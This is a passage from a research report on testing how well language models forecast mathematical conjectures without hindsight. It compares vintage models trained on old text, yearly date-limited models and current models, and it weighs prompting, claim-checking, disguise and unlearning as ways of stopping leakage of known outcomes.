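A clean corpus is little use if the predictor was trained on the answer. Wiles's proof appears many times in the training data of current language models, so they can classify Fermat's Last Theorem as true without using Hellegouarch's papers. The surest remedy is *true ignorance*, meaning that all of the model's training data predates the outcome. A tester can train a model only on text from before T, or ask a current model about conjectures settled after its training. Training on old text produces a weak model, but one that could be tested on a century of outcomes. Current models are strong, but only a few months of outcomes are recent enough to test them.

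### Models trained only on old text

A *vintage model* is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Its training text contains 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931.

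To keep later text out, Levine and colleagues built a program that detects short runs of words that don't belong to the period, and used it to filter the documents. The filter missed some later text. An earlier, smaller talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws of the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These facts wouldn't help with Mordell's conjecture, but they show that text from the 1930s and 1940s got in, and nobody knows whether any of it was mathematical.

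TypewriterLM, described by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) in *A Language Model from 1913*, has 7.24 billion parameters and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 still reached the model. They traced both leaks to volumes of long-running series that the catalogue had dated by the year the series began. This mistake is especially likely in mathematics because so much of it appears in journals. The *American Journal of Mathematics* began in 1878, so a filter that dates every volume to 1878 would admit volumes from the 1960s.

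Catalogue dates also missed modern editions in a Polish corpus for 1800 to 1918 (Kocur 2026, *Wieszcz-XIX*). A check of 3,978 documents found 13 scans from a lending collection of such editions, and the date field had flagged none of them.

For more recent freeze dates, there are yearly models that economists built to test forecasts of share prices. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT-Instruct, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The underlying models learned from dated web pages, news and scientific literature. The researchers then gave every version the same *instruction training*, which uses example questions and answers to teach a model to do what a user asks. They had GPT-4.1 reject any example that referred to something created, discovered or first important after 1999, and kept only those it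 passed with full confidence.

They checked for leaks by having each version complete a list of US presidents and sentences about major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. No version named a president or event from after its cutoff. The versions got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events from before their cutoffs right. They did not test theorems, so their result doesn't show that the 1999 version contains no mathematics from after 1999.

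Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, made a larger series for 2013 to 2024.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text | Known leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | New Deal, Second World War, United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Czechoslovakia, Civil Rights Act |
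| ChronoGPT-Instruct | Each year, 1999–2024 | 1.5 billion | 70 billion tokens | None found for presidents and events |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | Each year, 2013–2024 | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion tokens | None reported |

### How much mathematics they know

Nobody seems to have asked any of these models about a conjecture. The four colour conjecture, Mordell's conjecture, the class number one problem and Hilbert's tenth problem were all open at the end of 1930, so talkie could in principle be tested on most of the famous cases in this report. But there are good reasons to expect poor answers.

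Much important mathematics before 1931 appeared in German or French, including Hilbert's lecture and Poincaré's papers. TypewriterLM was trained only on English text and talkie mainly on English, so any exposure they had to this work was second-hand. Training models in other languages can be cheap. Kocur trained three Polish models for about $104, but the largest has 349 million parameters, about 1/37 of talkie's size.

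Scientific text is scarce even in English. TypewriterLM's corpus has only one collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society. It contains 70 million tokens across all the sciences, or 0.13% of the corpus. Library books make up almost 98%. Some of these are scientific, but the share that is mathematical is unknown.

Scanning then introduces errors into much of the available text. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, a model trained on machine-read pages reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer reading software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

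These figures are averages over general tests. Formulas are probably affected more than prose, partly because the cleaning removes them. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols. Kocur dropped lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic, and those lines held 52% of the text's digits. Such cleaning might keep the words "whence we obtain" on a page of algebra but remove the equation that follows.

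The models also reason badly. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, where guessing scores about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scored 51.6%. The yearly models have the same weakness. Kelly and colleagues' 2024 model scored 35% on the harder ARC questions, while Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size without a date limit, scored 55%. Kelly and colleagues write that a strict date limit reduces performance "very little", and their model came close to Gemma on a test of everyday common sense (72% against 76%), but the ARC gap seems more relevant to judging conjectures.

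The models also can't read much text at once. Kelly and colleagues' models take 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, and TypewriterLM takes 8,192. None of them could read a typical 30-page research paper at once, let alone a frozen corpus. Someone would have to summarise the evidence for them, and the summary could bring back the hindsight that the models were meant to avoid.

Period wording helps vintage models a little. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite everyday multiple-choice questions in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. A tester who uses a vintage model therefore has a second reason to keep the conjecture's original language.

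A vintage model trained on this little mathematics would make forecasts that reflect its own limitations more than what an informed person could have predicted. It could still help check whether a question's wording reveals the answer, because a model trained on text up to 1930 can't recognise a theorem proved in 1976 unless later text leaked into its corpus.

### Mathematics that counts as timeless

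Instruction training can introduce later mathematics into a model whose main training text contains none. Kelly and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5-nano, sort the training examples into timeless and time-sensitive, and kept the timeless ones. They justify keeping mathematical problems as "not subject to temporal drift", and their instructions to gpt-5-nano list "Math problems or solutions" among the texts to pass. As a result, 63,910 of the 64,191 examples (99.6%) in one mathematical collection were kept.

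The test in the instructions is whether a fact could become outdated. A theorem never does, so it passes however recently someone proved it. The instructions also set no cutoff year, so an example that is acceptable for the 2024 model is acceptable for the 2013 one. Their list of harmless sentences includes one about a feature of React 18, the 2022 version of a web programming tool.

Suppose a worked solution in the collection uses the Gaussian correlation inequality as a known fact. The filter would pass it as a maths solution, and the model for December 2013 would learn to rely on the inequality eight months before Royen posted a proof. Zhang and colleagues made the same exemption when they gave timeless truths the date $-\infty$, but here it affects what the model learns rather than how its reasons are graded.

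In practice the damage may be small. The collections are mostly school and competition problems, which seldom depend on recent research, and knowing a theorem wouldn't help Kelly and colleagues predict share prices. But a tester who uses such a model for conjectures can't assume that it wasn't trained on later results just because its makers filtered by date.

He and colleagues used a better criterion for this purpose, because they asked about anything *discovered* after 1999. This criterion is hard to apply to a bare mathematical statement, which has no date on it. For example, the statement that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive positive whole numbers that are perfect powers (squares, cubes and so on) doesn't show that Eugène Catalan conjectured it in 1844 and Preda Mihăilescu proved it in 2002. GPT-4.1 may well recognise such a famous result, but it is unlikely to know when someone first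 proved an obscure lemma.

Luo and colleagues avoided modern answers altogether. Each answer in TypewriterLM's instruction training comes from a passage published before the cutoff and may use only words from that passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". This works well against anachronisms like "television" but is less reliable for mathematics, because a new theorem can be stated in old words. A passage from 1890 could contain every word of "Four colours are enough for every map", so if a modern model puts the answer together, the vocabulary check won't catch it.

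The safest approach is to use only text written by the cutoff date, rather than later text about facts known by then. For a 1930 model, the tester could copy exercises and their solutions unchanged from textbooks published by 1930. This would leave far fewer examples, and the model would be worse at following instructions.

Modern influence can also enter when one model grades another. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After the process, their smaller version wrote in modern-style lists. If a grader like this rewarded good answers about open conjectures, it could teach the model which ones turned out to be true.

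### Asking current models about the resolutions of 2026

Testers who want a stronger predictor can use a current model and a conjecture settled after the model was trained. Until recently there were few important cases, but there have been several in 2026.

The table compares four of them with the release dates Adamczewski gives for three models. A model with fixed parameters can't have learned anything published after its release.

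| Conjecture | Outcome | Answer public | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | False | 20 May | Safe | Safe | Not shown to be safe |
| Jacobian conjecture | False | 19 July | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | 20 November | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Every operator has an invariant subspace | False | 2 December | Safe | Safe | Safe |

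The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced a disproof eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4.8. The model had almost certainly finished its main training before the announcement, but the release date doesn't prove this, so a careful tester would not use Opus 4.8 to test predictions about this conjecture.

The dates are unusually clear for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. Sutherland reported the same day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement. The proof was accepted a day after its release, whereas Perelman's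 took several years.

The tester still has to pick out the right claim. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter issue, also describes a 940-page human-written draft proof that went online the same day. Readers using AI reported problems in the draft within hours.

The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the zero point. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Anthropic published a counterexample on 2 December, credited to an internal Claude model. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the Lean version passed three independent proof checkers and does concern a Hilbert space. The type of space mattered because mathematicians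 already had counterexamples for the wider class of Banach spaces, and another of those would not have settled the question.

A model from before December 2026 may favor the wrong answer to this problem because in 2023 Per Enflo, who had found the first Banach-space counterexample, posted a claimed proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. As with Kempe's proof, the tester should keep this evidence, because a well-informed mathematician in November 2026 would have known about it.

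Four cases are far too few to evaluate a forecaster, and someone who called every conjecture false would get three of them right. A larger sample has to come mostly from obscure problems.

### Why a stated cutoff is not enough

A model's stated training cutoff, which usually falls months before its release, is a poor guide to what its training data contains. A test therefore can't safely include every conjecture settled after that date.

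Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, who tested models on dated versions of the same documents to see which version each model predicted best. The effective cutoff differed by topic and was often much older than the stated one. A recent copy of the web contains many old pages, and software that removes near-duplicates can keep an old version instead of a new one.

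An effective cutoff that is too old makes the forecast worse, although it doesn't reveal the answer. A model's description of a conjecture may be two years out of date and omit a partial result that any specialist would know. The tester can reduce this problem by supplying recent papers from before T.

The more serious risk is newer material. A model's maker may state the cutoff for the main body of text and then add later documents in instruction training, or update the model under the same name. If r is the release date of the exact version the tester uses and c is again the date of the first sound public resolution, the simplest safe rule is

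$$c>r$$

The tester must also turn off web search and use a version whose parameters don't change. If the release date is unknown, the tester can instead require that c fall well after the stated cutoff, perhaps by six months or a year. No study seems to have established how long this buffer should be for mathematics.

Testers sometimes need to leave a gap between a model's release and the announcement of a result, because part of the answer can circulate earlier. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) dates OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, to 8 September. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. A model released that summer could have read some of the earlier work. That work would be legitimate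 evidence, but the tester should record it because it could make the forecast much easier.

Private knowledge is harder to trace. Torres reports that Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, discussed a constraint on the timing of the Riemann announcement with the company's leadership. The proof also took months of work with Claude. People inside the company may therefore have known about the proof before 20 November. There is no sign that any of this work entered a model's training data, but outsiders can't check. For results from an AI company, it is safer to use another company's model, or one released before the work began.

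The tester also has less control over the freeze date T than with a frozen corpus, because T falls somewhere before the chosen model's release and the exact day differs by topic. This matters little for predicting whether a conjecture is true, but more for predicting when someone will settle it.

### When the model solves the problem

A strong model that has never seen the answer may find it. Alpöge said that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came from using Claude Fable 5. If a tester had asked that model for a probability in early July and given it enough time and computing power, a confident "false" might have come from a successful search rather than from judgement.

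OEIS Open shows how common this could be with less famous conjectures. Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them (the 147 mentioned earlier), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Successful attempts cost $6 to $10 on average, against a limit of $50. Adamczewski gave the models Lean, Python and algebra software, but no internet access. Letting them search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022 made no difference to their success on a sample of 100 conjectures, so computation seems to matter more than reading for conjectures like these.

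One of the disproofs shows how far apart judgement and search can be. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun made a conjecture about the numbers $2^k-k$. For a given n, let a(n) be how many of them you have to take, starting from k = 1, before they leave every possible remainder on division by n. Sun conjectured that

$$a(n)<2(p_n-1)$$

where $p_n$ is the nth prime. It fails at n = 550,172, where a(n) is at least 17,135,927 and the right-hand side is at most 17,135,926. A mathematician who had checked the first few thousand cases could sensibly have given the conjecture a probability of 0.9. The model found and proved the counterexample for $56, and could then have given a probability of 0.

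Cutting the budget reduces such successes, but only gradually. Adamczewski found that each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points to the share of conjectures resolved. If the same pattern holds at lower budgets, Opus 4.8 would still resolve about 20% of them with the limit cut from $50 to $5.

Conjectures settled in 2026 make this worse, because AI settled many of them. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's reporting. A sample of recent resolutions therefore contains an unusually large share of problems that a model like the predictor can solve.

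The following rules for separating proofs from forecasts are a proposal.

1. Ask for the probability first. Give the model the statement and any permitted papers, but no code or search, and allow one attempt with a fixed number of tokens for reasoning. Record the answer before starting anything else.

2. Run the proof attempt separately, with the same tools, token limit and number of tries for every conjecture. Tokens are a better unit than dollars because prices change, although a token from a larger model still buys more computation. Record the exact model version too.

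3. Check the model's proofs and counterexamples like any other claimed resolution. Someone should also read the reasoning behind the first answer, since a model can find a short proof without tools.

4. Report the share solved, the Brier score for all conjectures, and the Brier score for those that the model did not solve. The unsolved ones are harder than average, so compare every predictor on the same set.

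5. Repeat the first step with at least one larger reasoning limit. If the score improves only on conjectures that the model can prove, the extra computation has bought proofs and not better judgement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 30 of 100 conjectures and gives each of these a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, correctly. On the other 70, it averages a Brier score of 0.24. Its overall average is

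$$0.3\times0.0001+0.7\times0.24\approx0.168$$

Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Almost all of the model's large improvement on that score comes from the 30 proofs, and it did barely better than chance on the conjectures that required judgement.

### Choosing between them

A current model with downloadable parameters is probably the best choice for a test that begins now. The tester can save a copy, fix a list of open conjectures, and score each forecast when someone settles the conjecture. However long the test runs, the saved copy remains available and contains no information about the outcomes, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it offers only online.

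This doesn't help with the conjectures of 1900 or 1980, because no existing model is good enough at mathematics to judge them and was also trained without their outcomes. Testers are therefore tempted to instruct a current model to ignore later results.

| Predictor | Cleanliness | Strength | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage models, such as talkie and TypewriterLM | Fairly good, but some later events got in and nobody has checked for theorems | Very weak, with little mathematics and damaged formulas | Large: conjectures open in 1913 or 1930 and settled since |
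| Yearly models, such as ChronoGPT-Instruct | Good for public events, uncertain for theorems because of instruction training | Weak, and able to read only short texts | Medium: conjectures settled since 1999 at the earliest |
| Current model, conjectures settled after its stated cutoff | Uncertain, because later training may include newer text | Strong | Small, but larger than if the tester waits for the release date |
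| Current model, conjectures settled after its release | Very good, apart from its maker's private results | Strong enough to solve some of the questions | Small: a few famous problems and many obscure ones |
| Current model, with a further buffer of several months | Best | Strong, but no longer the latest model | Smallest at first, and growing with time |

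## Asking a current model to ignore what it knows

For the conjectures of 1900 or 1980, a tester can ask a current model for *simulated ignorance*, which means answering as if it didn't know what happened after the freeze date. The easiest way is to tell the model to "use only information available before 1 January 1981". With more effort, the tester can check whether the model's reasons include later information, disguise the conjecture, or alter the model so that it no longer recalls the outcome. Almost all the evidence on these methods comes from tests on world events, share prices and general knowledge. Nobody seems to have tried them on forecasts about conjectures.

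### Instructions

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's training cutoff, so all the models had probably seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after every model's cutoff, so none had. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was before any of the questions resolved. If the instruction worked, the models' Brier scores with it would be about the same on both sets.

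Without the instruction to ignore what they knew, the models did much better on the questions whose answers they had seen. The instruction closed 48% of this gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models remember heavily reported events better. If so, the instruction would work less well for a famous conjecture like Fermat's Last Theorem than for an obscure Erdős problem.

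Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues gave the instruction and also asked the models to reason step by step, more than 98% of the written reasoning contained no detectable reference to later information. But the gap in Brier scores was still 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering.

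Two checks count against the possibility that the newer questions were simply harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. Li and colleagues also looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither had seen.

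*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports better results for some kinds of knowledge. It used two carefully designed instructions and counted a success when the model moved from the present-day answer towards the one that fitted the earlier date.

| What the model should forget | Example | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% | 84–90% |
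| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% | 57–67% |
| Events that affected the answer | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% | 48–72% |

In the last example, the correct answer as of 2018 is 2020, because nobody knew then that a pandemic would delay the games. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to determine which facts from its training to ignore.

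The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning models because they measure different things. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* measures whether the answer changes, and reasoning helps a model work out what people expected in 2018. Li and colleagues measure whether a model's probabilities are still more accurate than they would be without knowledge of the outcome. A model that lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.8 has changed its answer but may still be using that knowledge.

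For conjectures, whether a model changes its answer when asked to ignore what it knows is a poor measure of success. A well-informed forecaster in 2001 could already have thought the Poincaré conjecture probably true, so a model asked to answer as of 2001 may be right to answer "true" and may be overcorrecting if it switches to "false". The Brier score at least doesn't reward a model just for changing its answer.

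### Better instructions

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that the instruction worked better before the question than after it. They also trained two small models to judge whether an answer used information from after a given date, which cut average leakage by about 42 and 38 percentage points. But their method depends on the date each fact became verifiable, which is hard to define for a mathematical statement.

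Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models write one or two short sentences before answering. In *self-recall*, the model restates its cutoff date. In *question-recall*, it names relevant facts from before that date, with their years. For the Gaussian correlation inequality as of 2013, a model might write that its knowledge ends in 2013 and that the two-dimensional case was proved in 1977.

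For the questions about affected events, they counted only answers that were right for the earlier date, which is a stricter measure. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 51% with a plain instruction to 66% with self-recall followed by question-recall. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because this brought up later events. By the older measure, the plain instruction succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the same model and a similar prompt in the 2025 study. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference, because Asai and colleagues kept only those that all their models could answer without a cutoff.

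They also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 named historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The right answer was always "no", and the model gave it 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 90% with the combined method. But the name of a battle suggests that it took place, so the test mostly measures whether the model follows the instruction, which it can do by answering "no" every time without having forgotten anything.

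Even the date in the instruction can lead a model to recall what happened around that time. In *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), models made market forecasts from the same economic data with the true date, a false date or no date. The date influenced the forecasts of all six models from 2026, which were more pessimistic when a false date placed the data in a crisis. A freeze date of 1 November 2002 could similarly lead a model to recall Perelman's first preprint, which appeared that month. Using one round date for every conjecture is safer.

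### Checking each claim

A tester can check the model's reasons instead of trusting it to follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues' system, TimeSPEC, does this in five steps.

1. A model searches the web with a date filter, then drafts a forecast and the reasons for it.
2. A supervisor splits the reasons into single claims and sorts them into nine types. It accepts timeless definitions and stable facts without a search, rejects claims that state the outcome or its consequences, and checks the dates of the rest.
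3. If the supervisor rejects any claims, the model searches again and writes a new draft, using the claims that passed.
4. The supervisor checks the new draft in the same way.
5. A final step produces the forecast from only the question and the approved claims.

The supervisor looks up dates because models can get them wrong. For example, on a question dated 1 September 2018 about whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet, Qwen3.5 dated the settlement to late August, but a search showed that it happened on 29 September.

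Zhang and colleagues measure leakage by repeating the forecast with different subsets of the claims and estimating how much each claim influences it. The leakage rate is the share of this influence that comes from claims dated after the freeze. They tested four methods on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' training cutoffs. The table shows their accuracy figures converted to Brier scores.

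| Method | Qwen3.5: leakage, Brier | Kimi K2.5: leakage, Brier | Claude Sonnet 4: leakage, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
| Instruction and claim check | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Instruction and date-filtered search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removed most of the leakage from search and, for Qwen, kept more than half of the score improvement. On 827 questions that resolved after the models' training, it reduced leakage from 17–19% to 3–4%. All of that leakage must have come from the search results, so TimeSPEC is useful for catching misdated documents.

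The leakage rate measures only the leakage that appears in a model's written reasoning, and Li and colleagues found inflated scores even when that reasoning showed none. TimeSPEC's final step still uses a language model that may have learned the outcome in training, even if its prompt contains only approved claims. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the leaked information is "blocked rather than removed".

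In Zhang and colleagues' test on share prices, Qwen ranked groups of five stocks, as of 1 December 2019, by their expected returns over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation to the true ranking, it scored 0.704 with an instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues treat the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time. But the measured leakage with TimeSPEC was still 12%, so hindsight may account for some of that score too.

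### Why a lemma passes the date check

Mathematics has a further problem, because a model can remember a useful lemma and then prove it again. Suppose the question is whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, as of the end of 1980. The model supposes that $a^p+b^p=c^p$ for some prime p above 2 and writes down the elliptic curve

$$y^2=x(x-a^p)(x+b^p)$$

The right-hand side is zero at $0$, $a^p$ and $-b^p$. The distances between these points are $a^p$, $b^p$ and $a^p+b^p=c^p$. The curve's discriminant is 16 times the square of the product of these distances, or $16(abc)^{2p}$. The model writes that this is a strange discriminant for such a curve, concludes that the curve probably can't exist, and gives the theorem a probability of 0.97.

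Every step is algebra that a mathematician could have checked in 1980, so TimeSPEC would accept the calculation as timeless. The decision to look at this curve probably came from later mathematics, but it isn't a claim that can be dated.

Checking when the lemma was first published wouldn't help here, since Hellegouarch had already published work on such curves in the 1970s. Rejecting lemmas first published after 1980 would catch some leaks, but it would also reject any that the model had worked out for itself.

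The computation budget helps only if it covers finding the lemma as well as checking it. A model that remembers Lander and Parkin's equation can check it without repeating the search. The tester could give the same budget to a prover that has never seen the later mathematics and ask it to find the lemma, but for most freeze dates no good enough prover exists.

### Disguising the conjecture

A model can't recall the outcome of a conjecture it doesn't recognise. Stating the conjecture in the wording of its time removes later names and definitions, but a model may still recognise the statement, so disguising it requires further changes.

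The simplest way to disguise a problem is to rename its objects. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, did this with 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. In a problem about a buoy, they renamed the volume "surfacearea" in one version and "mnbvcxza" in another. Across 18 models, renaming lowered accuracy only slightly. Changing the numbers and the setting while keeping the plan of proof lowered it much more.

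These results suggest that renaming alone is a weak disguise, but they don't show whether the models recognised the problems, because a model can solve a renamed problem by memory or by reasoning. The stronger change can't be used on conjectures, because it produces a different statement with a different answer. If the tester changes the exponents in Euler's conjecture, the 1966 counterexample no longer settles the question.

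The tester can instead restate the conjecture in an equivalent form. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives examples from olympiad problems, such as replacing three positive numbers with combinations of the sides of a triangle. For the class number one problem, a theorem of Georg Rabinowitsch from 1913 allows a more thorough disguise:

> Is there a whole number p greater than 41 such that $n^2+n+p$ is prime for every whole number n from 0 to p − 2?

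A "yes" would mean that a tenth number system exists, so the two questions have the same answer. The new version doesn't mention number systems or factoring, and Rabinowitsch's theorem was known well before a freeze at the end of 1950. But the polynomial with p = 41 is famous, so a current model would probably recognise it. A less familiar restatement might need a theorem from after T, or make an approachable question obscure.

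The best direct evidence on recognition comes from finance. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, stock symbols, people, dates and price movements from company news, then asked models to pick the company from four candidates in the same industry. Three commercial models were right in 62–74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. A smaller open model was right in 32%.

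A tester could do the same with conjectures by asking the model, after its forecast, to pick the original from four conjectures of the same field and decade. If it picks correctly much more often than one time in four, the disguise has failed. The model would probably recognize conjectures more often than companies, because an equivalent restatement has to keep all of a conjecture's mathematical content, while a news item is only one of thousands about its company.

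Disguise also removes legitimate evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) makes this point about company reports, where a firm's identity can help a reader interpret the text. A forecaster in 1950 knew that Gauss had raised the class number one problem and that strong mathematicians had failed to settle it, but the disguised version hides this. To supply the frozen corpus, the tester would also have to disguise every paper in it, including the notation and references, so the method is practical mainly for forecasts from the statement alone.

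### Unlearning

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer produces particular knowledge. The closest experiment to a historical test in mathematics is *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 20 algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors and Volker Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. For each algorithm, they trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters by rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about it. Afterwards, the models' answers to 90–96% of test questions revealed nothing about the algorithm. The researchers then set a programming task that needed the algorithm and let the models run code.

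Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not reinvented by any model. Two of the models found Euclid's algorithm in 37.5% of attempts, but none found Strassen's. With step-by-step hints, success on Strassen's algorithm rose to 25% for one model and 88% for another, which suggests that the unlearning hadn't destroyed their ability to program.

Zhao and colleagues can't be sure that the knowledge was gone, because a model that avoids an algorithm's name might still remember how it works. They therefore treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent without that knowledge. But blocking words related to the name, without any unlearning, also caused large drops in success, so some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be the loss of a useful cue.

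Unlearning can also stop a model from giving a fact in answer to one question but not in answer to another. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and trained a model to forget using only one set. In one test on computer science, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the set used in training, but only from 89% to 88% on the other. A model might similarly stop answering "Is Mordell's conjecture true?" correctly but still answer that Faltings won a Fields Medal for proving it.

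In some runs the forgetting did spread to the other questions, but the model also lost broader knowledge. With Llama 3 and medical claims, one method cut accuracy from 72% to 27% on the trained set and from 56% to 15% on the other questions. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 65% to 47%.

Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured this kind of damage by subject in *PreUnlearn*. They tried to make Llama 3.1 forget sets of Wikipedia passages, then asked it multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the target passages (from 61% to 52%), 3.6 points on other passages from the same subject, and 2.9 points on unrelated subjects. A tester who tries to remove a theorem may therefore weaken the model's grasp of nearby mathematics and still leave much of its memory of the theorem intact.

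*Divergence decoding* leaves the large model unchanged and, as described in *Divergence Decoding* (2026), adds two small models, only one of which has learned the material to be ignored. At each word, the method uses the difference between the small models' predictions to adjust the large model's prediction, to approximate a large model that never saw the material. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) reports that this reduced a bias in stock selection. For conjectures, the small models would have to understand enough mathematics for the difference between their predictions to capture the effect of a later theorem, which seems unlikely.

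The problem of deduction remains even with perfect unlearning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes *deep unlearning*, which requires that the model can't infer the target fact from what it still knows. A theorem follows from the axioms, so fully meeting this requirement would mean removing the axioms or the model's ability to reason.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a theorem from a model, along with its paraphrases, supporting lemmas and the chains of reasoning that lead to it, then asking the model to prove it again in Lean. The paper reports no results. This method could test whether a model can rediscover a proof, but testing a forecast requires removing different material. For a forecast about the four colour conjecture as of 1940, the tester would need to remove Appel and Haken's proof but keep Kempe's method, which the proof built on, because every specialist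 already knew it. The tester would also need to remove the later knowledge that Kempe's approach was the one to pursue.

### What simulated ignorance is good for

Simulated ignorance works well for debugging, because debugging doesn't depend on whether the model actually ignores what it knows. Before paying for a vintage model or waiting for new results, a tester can run the whole procedure on a current model to check that it returns valid probabilities, that the search tool finds the right papers, and that the scoring program handles independent statements.

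Changing the stated date can also expose hindsight. Following Jia, the tester could give a model the same papers on the four colour conjecture, all from before 1970, and say in one run that the date is 1970 and in another that it is 1980. If the model gives a much higher probability in the 1980 run, it is probably remembering the proof of 1976. If it doesn't, it may be using its memory of the proof in both runs.

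A current model's score also gives a rough upper limit on its real skill, since knowing the outcomes usually improves the score. In the earlier invented example, always answering 0.65 gave a Brier score of 0.226. If a current model told to ignore the outcomes scores 0.215, its judgement probably beats that baseline by no more than 0.011. But this limit can fail if the model overcorrects, for example by giving a conjecture it remembers as false a higher probability than it would have given without the memory. Estimating how much a particular score is inflated requires separate controls.

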